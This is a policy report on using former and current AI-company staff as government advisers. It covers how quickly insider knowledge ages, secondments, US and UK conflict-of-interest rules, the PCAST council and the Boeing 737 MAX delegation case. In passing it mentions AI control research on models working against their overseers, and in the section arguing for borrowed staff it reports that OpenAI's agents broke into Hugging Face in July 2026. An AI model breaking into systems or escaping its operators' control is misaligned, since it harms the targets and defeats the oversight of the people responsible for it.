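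Leung's background is more in policy than in building models. She wrote her doctorate at Oxford on who would govern AI and, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*, helped found that research group. Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) reports that she worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023 as a policy adviser and governance lead. *Jade Leung (engineer)*, a copy of her Wikipedia entry, dates her move to AISI to October 2023. She is its chief technology officer and mainly leads its work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser, reporting directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. She had left OpenAI almost two years earlier.

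Irving had much more experience of frontier research, having led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He left DeepMind in December 2023 and joined AISI the following April as a research director, later becoming chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalls that within days of his joining, colleagues asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul commitments, voluntary safety promises by AI companies. He also started a team on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

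In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving says that before taking the job, he asked what he would do at the AI Security Institute (AISI) if other people were already testing models. When someone asked what he thought, he filled a whiteboard with topics. A government without frontier experience would have struggled to write that list. Both of his essays encourage other researchers to apply to AISI, so they focus on what went well. He has since left to start a nonprofit but planned to keep advising AISI, which by November 2026 listed him as its former chief scientist.

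Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center and started a project to test developers' models from outside, which became the nonprofit METR, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024). The US government appointed him head of AI safety at its new institute on 16 April 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024). By then his inside knowledge of OpenAI was about three years old, but he had worked on testing more recently.

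All three jobs involved designing tests or judging safety arguments. A recruit's skill matters more for that work than her memory of one company's plans.

### How long different knowledge lasts

| Kind of knowledge | Example | Estimated useful life |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models and plans | Which model comes next, and how it did in early tests | Months |
| Training and testing methods | How much more a model can do when testers give it better tools | A year or so |
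| How companies decide, and what to ask them | Who can delay a launch, and what would persuade them to | Years |

These durations are rough estimates, not the results of a study of former employees. Recent events give some idea of whether they are realistic.

Anthropic began using its model Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and made it public on 7 April, according to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. Someone who resigned in early March could have told an official that the model existed, but that was public knowledge a month later. She might remember unpublished details for much longer, but they would matter less each time the company replaced the model. The letter about Rishi Sunak's work for AI companies after he left office used similar reasoning about the inside information he had from his time as prime minister.

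Knowledge of methods lasts somewhat longer, but it also goes out of date. Research on AI control tries to limit the harm a model could do even if it were working against its overseers. Irving writes that no developer had such protections in place when AISI began this research. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced systems that monitor what their models do. A researcher who left either company in 2024 and relied on memory would therefore misinform a minister about one of the main safeguards.

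Work inside the companies has also changed quickly. In Anthropic's surveys, staff estimated the speed-up from AI coding tools at 1.25 times in September 2025 and four times in April 2026, the AI Futures Project reports. The surveys used different averages, and employees probably overestimate how much the tools help them. But even if the increase was much smaller, someone who left in the summer of 2025 would never have seen how the company's engineers now work.

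Some technical knowledge ages much more slowly. In 2024, NIST still described the training method that Christiano had worked on at OpenAI as "foundational". A former researcher's understanding of the general idea behind a method, and of how it tends to go wrong, may well stay useful several years longer than their knowledge of its exact details.

Knowledge of how companies take decisions should last longest because it depends on incentives that change slowly. In 2024 Irving wrote that most people at AI companies mean well, but that market forces constantly push them to put speed ahead of caution. An adviser who has seen this happen can suggest questions that remain useful long after her facts have gone stale:

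- What test result would have made you delay this release?
- Who could have ordered the delay, and have they ever done it?
- How long did the testers have, and which tools could they use?
- What did they want to try but run out of time for?

A company that took its tests seriously should be able to answer with names, dates and numbers. If it can't say which test result would have delayed the release, it probably never chose one.

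An adviser's knowledge of the people and formal procedures can go out of date much sooner. Someone who left OpenAI in early 2024 knew a company where Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike still led a team working on how to control future, far more capable AI. Fortune (2024) reports that by late August both had left, along with at least eight other people, including Collin Burns and the co-founder John Schulman. OpenAI also reorganised its ownership and governance in October 2025. By then, the former employee's account of who decided what would have been mostly out of date, though she could still explain how a launch date affects a safety team.

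### What a year away means in numbers

METR measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, which is close to what AISI and Anthropic estimated in 2026, an adviser who left a developer a year ago has missed an eightfold increase. In January 2026 METR estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would make the increase about 17-fold. After two years away, the increase would be 64-fold at the first rate and almost 300-fold at the second.

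The gap could matter a great deal for advice that assumes a certain level of ability. Suppose that when the adviser left, the best model could complete tasks that take a person one hour. She tells the government that a company can safely leave an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) unchecked until the end of the day, because it will get stuck before it can do much harm. A year later, the best model can complete tasks that take a person 8 to 17 hours, and her advice could be dangerous. But it would still make sense to ask who checks the agent's work and whether they can stop it.

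These factors measure how much the models have changed, mainly at writing software, so they don't show that the adviser's knowledge is worth an eighth or a seventeenth of what it was. She can still read the latest public results, and knowing how testers produce them may help her interpret them. The measure is also a poor guide to how often a model succeeds at tasks that need near-perfect reliability, or to how dangerous the model is. The AI Futures Project considers it unclear what task length would correspond to AI that could replace a company's programmers.

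The exact factor is also uncertain, because shortening the doubling time by about a month more than doubles the change over a year. It is safest for an adviser to date any claim about what models can do and recheck it before an official relies on it.

### What Kokotajlo's forecasts can show

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and left in April 2024. A year later he and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over more and more of AI research and becomes far more capable than people by early 2028. The scenario includes many specific predictions, so we can check how well a group led by a former employee understood where the companies were heading.

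In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 from the *AI 2027* scenario. Overall, measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). At that rate, something the scenario expected to take 12 months would take about 18. The group judged most of its non-numerical predictions to be on schedule.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
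|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its overall estimate to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace. It also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including those for benchmark scores in mid-2025, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean that events had moved closer to the predicted pace. The group called its section on early 2026 very accurate but the one on the middle of the year more of a miss, because China had apparently not merged its AI projects as the scenario expected. The group graded its own predictions, but it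 published them with the results so that others could check.

This is a respectable record, but it is weak evidence that Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI helped. He wrote a successful forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021, before OpenAI hired him. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a "basically reasonable history" of the next four years. The blog's writer worked on *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge, but if he is right, Kokotajlo could forecast well without inside knowledge.

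Kokotajlo also had help from his co-authors. One of them, Eli Lifland, was a leading competitive forecaster, and others came from AI policy and the study of computer hardware. Nobody can separate what Kokotajlo remembered from what his colleagues worked out from public data. By publication, Kokotajlo's median date for the takeoff had slipped from 2027 to 2028, and his colleagues' dates were mostly later, so most of them expected events to move more slowly than in the scenario.

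Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Respondents to a survey about 2025 expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks, so the general outlook of Kokotajlo's group could explain its error on SWE-bench Verified. The group predicted revenue much better than the survey respondents, who underestimated it by about half. Kokotajlo may have had a better sense of how fast the business could grow, but one good prediction could also be luck.

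The grading also shows how little the group knew about some current company facts. Almost two years after Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the group's best guess was that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. It described its uncertainty as extremely wide, though many people inside the companies would have known the answer.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also left OpenAI in 2024, published an essay called *Situational Awareness* that June. Because he was its only author, it is a slightly better test of how one former employee's knowledge ages. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded the essay's major predictions and found three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong one was that open-source models would fade. Someone who has worked for a company that keeps its models secret might well underestimate its outside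 competitors, but one wrong prediction isn't enough to establish that.

A better test would put the same questions to people who had recently left a developer and to outsiders with equally good forecasting records, then compare the two groups' scores. If the former staff did better only in the first six months after leaving, a government would know roughly how quickly to act on their advice.

### Keeping an adviser up to date

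Access to models before release is probably the best way for a government adviser to stay current. The AI Security Institute says its work with companies gives it "privileged access" to their development approaches and lets it support their safety decisions. Leung left OpenAI three years ago, so what she learns through this access must by now matter much more than her memory of the company's work.

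But that access is voluntary, so an adviser who expects to need it again in three months has a reason to soften a harsh finding, even if nobody asks her to. If she also helped the company design a safeguard, she may later have to judge her own work. Refusing a test the companies used to allow would look suspicious, so the pressure on her is likely to be strongest over the wording or timing of a report, which the public would not see.

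Incident reports leave advisers less dependent on the company when the law requires them. A former employee can be especially useful in reading them, since she may notice that a report describes what the model did but omits who saw the first warning and how long they took to act. But the company still writes the reports and has some room to decide what counts as an incident. The reports also cover only failures, so an adviser who relied on them might know nothing about a new training method that had worked well.

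A former colleague who still works at the company can often tell an adviser in ten minutes which published result the company's own staff distrust. But the colleague may be breaking a contract by doing so, and an adviser who wants to protect her source can't show an official the evidence. People who stay at the company also tend to think it is doing the right thing.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project reports that some company researchers it respects keep saying, in public and in private, that automated AI research will arrive even sooner than the group expects. The group sensibly gives their view only a little weight, because many other researchers expect it to take longer.

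Advisers update their knowledge most thoroughly by going back to a company, but the government may then be unable to use it. On 9 September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, while remaining a senior technical adviser at the US testing centre. He also sits on the committee that oversees safety across the company. The foundation says that in his government role he will stay out of all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI. The testing centre has therefore lost his help with evaluations, the work it originally hired him to do, and he cannot advise it on the company he will soon know best.

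### Shares, loyalties and grievances

A former employee's shares can keep gaining value while her knowledge of the company's models goes out of date. Anthropic was worth about $60 billion in April 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten, and its value briefly passed $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026. An employee who left in April 2025 with shares worth $300,000 would have held about $10 million at the peak, or somewhat less after allowing for new shares the company issued in between. Her knowledge of its models would by then have been 19 months old. An official who asked about her shares only when she was appointed as an adviser would have badly underestimated her financial interest in the company.

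The public often cannot judge these interests. NIST's profile of Christiano and AISI's descriptions of Leung and Irving include their former employers but not whether they kept any shares.

Former staff can also keep a company's beliefs even when they have no financial stake in it. When Irving left DeepMind, he assumed that the technical safety research he cared about was better done inside a developer, where researchers had larger models and deeper access. In *Reflections on AISI*, he calls this a "bad take" and blames his "AI lab blinders". He now thinks that safety teams inside companies choose from a fairly narrow range of approaches, partly because of groupthink. He was about to start an independent research organisation when he wrote this, so he had a reason to stress the value of independence. But if he is right, a government that hired only from developers could adopt the same narrow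 range of ideas and mistake it for expert agreement.

The Financial News (2026) reports that Christiano's appointment to the OpenAI board has added to suspicions that AI companies recruit people from government and academia to influence regulation. But in his first public statement, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these were subjective estimates.

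A reader discussing *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* on the forum LessWrong argued that Christiano had softened his tone because he was now a director. Outsiders can't tell what he would otherwise have written. Christiano says that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, and an official could reasonably judge a director's reassurances by the same standard.

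A grievance can instead bias an adviser against the company. An employee who resigned in protest may remember the promises managers broke but forget the launches they delayed for good reasons. If she resigned publicly, she may also be embarrassed to admit later that the company has improved.

Kokotajlo has said he lost trust in OpenAI's leadership, which gives him a possible motive to exaggerate. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than happened, but forecasters with no known quarrel with OpenAI also overestimated progress on software tests. In 2025, his group also moved its forecasts to later dates, which someone determined to alarm people probably would not have done. This is mildly reassuring about his forecasts, but less so about his view of OpenAI's managers, where a personal grievance would matter more.

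Former employees can be useful advisers even if they have feelings about the company. An official could put the same question to one who resigned in protest and one who still owns shares, and let each respond to the other's answer. The two should have left at about the same time, because otherwise their disagreement may only reflect changes at the company between their departures.

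## Secondees and part-time advisers who keep their company ties

Some advisers work for the government for a few months, or a few days a week, while still employed by a company with a stake in what the government decides. Their knowledge is as current as anyone's, because they may have been working on the newest models last week. But their pay, shares and next promotion still depend on the company.

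In a secondment, an organisation lends an employee to a government for a fixed time. Governments also use part-time advisers, reserve officers, company-funded fellows and councils of business leaders. The American aviation regulator relies on manufacturers' employees for some of its checks.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who manages the work | Where the person goes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| US special government employee | The government or nobody; an outside employer may go on paying | The agency or the White House | Usually stays in an outside job throughout |
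| Assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The home organisation, the agency or both | The agency | Back to a university, nonprofit or other government |
| Army Reserve's Detachment 201 | The Army for days served, the company for the rest | The Army | Stays in the company job |
| UK secondment | The home organisation, the department or both | The department | Back to the home organisation |
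| Company-funded fellowship | The company, usually through an intermediary | The host department or legislator | Wherever the fellow finds work |
| US president's science council | Nobody, apart from travel costs | The council's co-chairs | Stays in the company job |
| Boeing staff who act for the aviation regulator | Boeing | Boeing, under the regulator's supervision | Stays at Boeing |

A government can remove part of a secondee's conflict of interest by paying her salary, but this is usually the smaller part. A secondee with shares in her company would still lose money if a new rule lowered their price. She would also go back to managers who knew what she had recommended.

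### Part-time government work in the United States

American law lets an agency take on a "special government employee" for up to 130 days in any 365-day period. The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down* explains that the limit applies to days worked, not to the length of the appointment. A year has about 260 working days, so an adviser can spend half her time in government and half at her company.

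Congress created the category of "special government employee" in 1962 so that agencies could consult outside experts without asking them to give up their careers. These employees face lighter ethics rules than ordinary officials. A special government employee may keep her company salary, and in many cases she may represent other people before the government on matters she hasn't worked on. If she serves for 60 days or fewer, her financial disclosure usually stays confidential.

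The main criminal law on conflicts of interest still applies to her. It forbids her to take part in a "particular matter" that would affect her own finances or her employer's. The term covers a contract with one company and can cover a rule aimed at one industry, but not broad policy that affects many different groups. An AI executive would have to stay out of a decision to buy her company's model. She could probably advise on whether the country needs more power stations, even though her company would benefit from cheap electricity.

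Officials can also grant a waiver, which lets someone take part in a decision despite a conflict of interest. The usual test is whether the person's financial interest is too small to be likely to affect their work. For members of advisory committees, an official can instead decide that the need for their services outweighs the possible conflict. This second test is easier to pass when experts are scarce, so it will be easiest in fields like frontier AI. It is also a weak check because the side that wants the adviser's help decides whether the test is met.

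The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 also lets agencies borrow people for up to two years, and then for up to two more. They can come from universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centres and some nonprofits, but not from for-profit firms. A university can therefore lend a professor who consults for OpenAI or Google, though neither company can lend its own staff under the Act. A separate law allows the Pentagon to exchange staff with companies. The company keeps paying its employee, who is not allowed to see non-public information that would be commercially valuable to the company.

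In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. The Army called their unit Detachment 201 and asked each of them for about 120 hours a year, or three working weeks. They kept their jobs, and the Army said it would exclude them from projects that could benefit their companies.

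That promise is hard to keep when the officers advise on how the Army should use new technology. An officer who persuades the Army to rely more on AI agents has not worked on any contract, but his company may win one later. Three days after the four men took their oaths, the Pentagon announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. There is no sign that Weil had a part in it, and officials must have negotiated it well before he joined. Still, outsiders cannot check how well the Army separates the officers' two roles.

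### The waivers for David Sacks

David Sacks, a partner at the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025. He served as a special government employee and stayed at Craft. The White House gave him two conflict-of-interest waivers that year.

According to the cryptocurrency waiver, Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of digital asset investments, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks. The waiver allowed Sacks to work on cryptocurrency policy despite his smaller remaining interests. A second waiver covered AI. In November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments he had kept, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI.

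The count is a poor measure of the size of his interest. Many of the stakes may have been tiny or held through funds, and the Times noted that his public filings did not give their remaining value. His spokeswoman said he had followed the rules and his government work had cost him money. Anyone who sold AI investments in 2025 probably did give up large gains.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether the investments affected his advice. The Straits Times reports that Sacks presided over a loosening of restrictions on exporting AI chips to China. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the campaign group Revolving Door Project, accuses him of steering policy to the industry's benefit. But Sacks and the president who chose him already favoured light regulation, so he might have given the same advice without the investments.

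The waivers could have settled more of this if they had given the dollar value of what he still owned. Officials could then have compared the sum with his total wealth and with limits used elsewhere, such as the $50,000 cutoff the FDA set for its advisers in 2008. Knowing only that an adviser has sold most of his holdings doesn't allow that comparison, because someone who sells 99% of a $500 million portfolio still has $5 million at stake.

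Sacks said on 26 March 2026 that his time as a special government employee was over. He became co-chair of the president's main science council, where he said he could make recommendations on a wider range of technology. He therefore kept a role in AI policy after the 130-day limit ended his earlier appointment.

### Borrowed staff in Britain's technology department

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which contains AISI, has taken staff from organisations with a strong interest in AI policy. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reports that the Tony Blair Institute and the Ellison Institute of Technology sent senior people to work there. Faculty, a British company that sells AI services, also placed an employee in the department.

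The Tony Blair Institute hired the senior civil servant who led the government's AI programme and immediately seconded that person back to the same job. openDemocracy calls this a potential loophole in the rules that stop former officials from lobbying their old colleagues. Those rules are designed for officials who leave government when they take an outside job. A secondee still speaks to the same colleagues every day as part of the job, so this contact doesn't look like lobbying.

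The department may have had a sensible reason for the arrangement, since it kept an official who knew the programme and whom it would otherwise have lost. But the official now had an outside employer to return to, one that campaigns for governments to adopt AI much faster.

The two institutes also share a backer in Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, which sells cloud computing, including to governments. He set up the Ellison Institute, and his foundation is the Tony Blair Institute's largest donor. The Tony Blair Institute denies that donors shape its advice. Even so, a minister who asked the two secondees separately might think their views were independent of each other, even though both their employers relied on Ellison's money.

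Fellowships put more distance between the company and the person it pays for. In July 2025 the British government announced that Meta would give $1 million to the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research, to place AI specialists in government for a year to build tools from open-source models. The fellows do not work for Meta and need not return to it. But Meta stood to gain if departments learned to rely on open-source models, because its Llama was then one of the best known.

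Congress has accepted similar help. In 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association said the companies had no say in who was chosen. Such a fellow has much less reason to please a sponsor than a secondee has to please her employer. Sponsors may still benefit, because a company that pays for fellows who build tools, but none who write inspection rules, influences what the government becomes good at.

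### Company leaders on the president's science council

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) gives the White House outside advice on science. When Trump re-established it, *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (White House, 2025) announced that members would come from industry, academia and government. Trump's order (Federal Register, 2025) allows up to 24 members, requires "diverse perspectives" from those outside government, and provides no pay. Members can receive security clearances if the council needs to discuss classified material.

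The White House named the first 13 outside members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) in March 2026. Twelve were executives, according to a Scientific American count reported in Daring Fireball's *Appointees to Trump’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). The other was John Martinis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. At least eight of the 13 members listed in Taylor's *White House Announces PCAST Members* (2026) led, had led or had founded companies that build AI, supply its chips and computers, or invest in it. They included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

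PCAST had a different makeup under earlier administrations. Of the 15 people who served on it in Trump's first term, eight were university scientists, five ran research or technology at companies, and only two were chief executives. Under President Biden, two-thirds of the 30 members belonged to the National Academies, the country's leading scientific societies, as Mervis (2026) reported in Science.

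The change from heads of research to chief executives may matter as much as the shortage of academics. A head of research is more likely to know how a test was run and which result to distrust, while a chief executive generally has more shares and spends less time in the laboratory. A government can instead appoint researchers from the same companies, as the Energy Department did in February 2026. Its new 21-person science committee includes William Dally of Nvidia and Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind, according to Bloomberg Law's *Energy Department Adds AI Experience to New Science Committee* (2026).

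PCAST's membership became more important in October 2026. Trump had set up a task force of officials, the Super Intelligence Force, after a series of AI security incidents. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). At its first meeting, it agreed to commission a PCAST report on AI risks, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability" (NDTV). The task force must also send Trump its own report within 120 days (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*), so it will need PCAST's findings by early 2027 if it is to use them in that report.

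By early December there was no public sign of the PCAST report. The council was due to meet on 6 November, but the administration cancelled the meeting that day. Sunil (2026), in *Trump administration cancels tech panel meeting including Nvidia, Meta CEOs*, reports that the Energy Department briefly listed 13 November as the new date, then withdrew it. Technology shares had fallen sharply the day before the cancellation, but CNA's *Trump administration delays meeting of high-profile tech panel* says the White House did not immediately explain the change. Two days later, the White House told the Associated Press only that Trump had commissioned the report.

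The task force did not wait for it. In November its officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, hoping the companies would report more incidents, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. On 3 December the task force met the companies that signed September's voluntary pact and agreed dates for them to appoint external auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

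Sacks has already given his opinion on the report's subject, telling CBS News in September, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fears of AI were "becoming a panic". He may be right, but if the report agrees with him, readers will struggle to tell whether the evidence persuaded the council or its members thought so all along. Rivalry between the members is unlikely to correct a shared bias, because many of their companies could lose money if the government concluded that frontier AI needed expensive controls. For the same reason, a warning from this council would be unusually persuasive.

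### What the law requires of an advisory council

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". It also requires those who set up a committee to prevent the appointing official and special interests from inappropriately influencing its advice. But the Act sets no quota for academics or limit on executives, and federal courts have disagreed about whether anyone can sue over a lack of balance. The White House could defend its choices by pointing to the range of industries on the council. It also said in March that it would soon appoint more members, and nine seats were still open, counting the two co-chairs as members.

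The Act's rules on openness are clearer. The government must announce meetings in advance, as a Federal Register notice (2021) of an earlier PCAST meeting shows, and must normally let the public attend and see the papers. It can close a session for reasons such as classified material. Smaller working groups can usually meet in private if they report to the full council, so the public may see the risk report only when it is nearly finished.

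The previous council followed these rules without much trouble. PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) record a livestreamed session in April 2024 at which members considered a report on AI for approval. PCAST's published rules let members of the public speak at its meetings for two minutes each and ten minutes in total, or send up to ten pages in writing. Ten minutes of public comment is a weak check on a council, but outsiders could at least watch the discussion and read the minutes. The present council has been less visible. Before the White House named its members, Representative Foushee complained in a letter that there were no recent public records of its progress or membership.

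The Act does not normally reveal what members own. Outside experts on such committees usually serve as special government employees, and those who attend a few meetings a year file their financial disclosures confidentially. The public can see that Zuckerberg has an interest in Meta, but not which AI start-ups another member has backed privately.

The Super Intelligence Force can avoid the open-meeting rules, because the Act exempts groups made up entirely of federal officials. The reported charter lists Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as external participants. A federal appeals court ruled in 2005 that outsiders who attend such a group's meetings do not count as members unless they have a vote or a veto. If Sacks and Rice have neither, they can probably advise the Force in private.

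### When Boeing's staff worked for the regulator

In aircraft certification, company employees do more than advise the regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design, and it has long let manufacturers' engineers carry out some of the checks. The FAA once chose these engineers, and they reported directly to it. Under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose them and they reported to Boeing managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them.

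The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification work to Boeing as the project went on. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans (32%). By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%).

The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's command. It relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

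After an 18-month investigation, the House Transportation Committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had withheld important information about its MCAS software from the FAA, pilots and airlines. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but none of them told the agency.

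Their silence does not prove that they put Boeing's profits first. They may have thought that later changes had solved the problem, or that telling the FAA was someone else's job. But the committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents had felt undue pressure in the role and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

The regulator's own staff had conflicts of another kind. The committee described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, and it called the FAA's oversight grossly insufficient. That January, another committee, an official one set up by the transportation secretary, had found that the certification system was effective and that delegation was a necessary part of it. The two conclusions can be reconciled because delegation had worked for decades on well-understood parts of aircraft but failed on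 a new system whose importance the regulator had not grasped.

Congress kept delegation and tried to make it safer. Under a law of December 2020:

- The FAA must approve each employee who acts for it, and must give those employees an adviser inside the agency.
- A manufacturer that interferes with their work can face a fine.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can change the flight path without the pilot's command.
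- Manufacturers' employees gained stronger protection for reporting dangers.

An expert panel required by the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the order of layoffs. This suggests that a direct line to the regulator helps an employee to speak but does not stop her employer from punishing her later.

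This arrangement would be harder to run for AI. The FAA had legal power to refuse approval, decades of accident data and settled methods for testing most parts of an aircraft, and it still missed the most important facts about MCAS. CAISI and AISI cannot block a release. Their staff would also find it harder to notice that a company's representative had left out a test, because frontier models have no agreed list of tests.

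### The case for borrowing people

The first argument for these arrangements is speed. Hiring an ordinary US federal employee takes about 100 days on average. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by nearly 80% in that time. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an official who wanted to know how they had got out would have needed help that week from someone who understood such systems.

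Secondees also know the companies' current systems, while a former employee's knowledge goes out of date and an academic may have no access to those systems. For some questions, a company engineer could be the only person who knows the answer, even if she has a conflict of interest.

Using company staff also saves the government money. In 2019 the acting head of the FAA told the Senate that doing in-house all the work the agency delegates to companies would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. If OpenAI lent staff to CAISI and kept paying them, the government would get help it could not afford to hire.

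These arguments are strongest when the government can check the result. A secondee could write software that helps testers run a model for longer, and permanent staff could test it on several companies' models. They could also ask her to explain a rival's published safety report, where her employer's interest would push her to find faults. It would be much riskier to ask her whether her own company should have to delay a release, or to let her draft the rule for such delays.

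An agency that gives secondees work that can be checked still needs its own staff who can check it. The FAA had one official for about every 33 Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. An AI office could easily end up with a similar ratio, since each free secondee makes it less urgent to hire and train permanent staff. The shortage of permanent staff would not be obvious until the companies recalled their secondees.

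## Divestment, recusal and clearance for experts who join government

A government with its own frontier AI experts would depend less on borrowed staff, but most people with that experience have ties to AI companies. They can sell their shares (divestment) or stay out of decisions that affect those shares (recusal). If the job involves classified information, they also need a security clearance, which allows them to see it once they have been vetted.

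### From job offer to first decision

Suppose CAISI offered a job to an Anthropic researcher in January 2026, when she owned 100,000 of the company's shares. (Share numbers and prices here are adjusted for Anthropic's ten-for-one split that September.) If she resigned, she would keep those shares but would normally lose any she hadn't yet earned.

Section 208 of the federal criminal code, which also binds part-time advisers, would then limit her work. Under the U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), it applies to recommendations, advice and investigations as well as final decisions, so she could break the law just by briefing her director. It covers her own financial interests and those of her spouse, her young children and any organisation with which she is negotiating for a job. According to the Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016), the law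 applies only if the matter would have a "direct and predictable effect" on one of these interests.

A breach of section 208 can bring a year in prison, or five years if it is wilful, but prosecutors rarely use the law. TRAC, a research centre that publishes court statistics, counts two prosecutions under it in the 2026 fiscal year. In practice the rule relies on ethics officers, who review a recruit's holdings and tell her what to sell or avoid.

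Officials may usually ignore small holdings in listed companies. The long-standing limit is $15,000 when a case concerns a particular company. That exemption doesn't cover unlisted shares, so before Anthropic went public, even $1,000 of its stock could have disqualified the researcher unless she got a waiver.

Even if she sold everything, a separate ethics regulation would still limit her work. For a year after leaving the company, she should normally stay out of any matter in which it is a party if a reasonable person would question her impartiality. Her agency can make an exception if it needs her badly enough. The limit becomes two years if the company gave her a special payment of more than $10,000 before she joined government. Letting her keep shares she had not yet earned could count as such a payment.

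| Decision | While she owns the shares | Shares sold, first year | Shares sold, after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing Anthropic's new model | Barred | Normally barred | Allowed |
| Testing a rival's model | Barred if the result would directly and predictably affect Anthropic | Allowed | Allowed |
| Writing a test standard for all frontier developers | Probably barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| Advising on computing in schools | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

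An Anthropic employee might join CAISI in early April, sell her shares later that month, and be asked in June whether a new Anthropic model needs a public warning. She may know more about the company's testing than anyone else at CAISI, but a one-year limit requires her to recuse herself. By the time the year is up, much of what she knew about Anthropic's models will be out of date. Yet in July she could help write a standard that binds Anthropic and all its rivals, because the limit covers only matters that involve specific parties. It prevents obvious favours to a former employer but does little about a general sympathy with the industry.

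### Tax, and the trouble with unlisted shares

A large sale normally brings a large tax bill, but Section 1043 of the tax code lets some officials postpone it. The Office of Government Ethics must first certify that the sale is reasonably necessary to avoid a conflict. After selling, the official has 60 days to put the proceeds into US government bonds or approved diversified funds. She pays the tax on her original gain when she sells those.

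Only a government employee can get the certificate, and she must get it before she sells. A recruit who sells her holdings before her first day therefore loses the benefit. The law also covers only gains from selling property, so it does not postpone the income tax usually due when someone exercises ordinary stock options.

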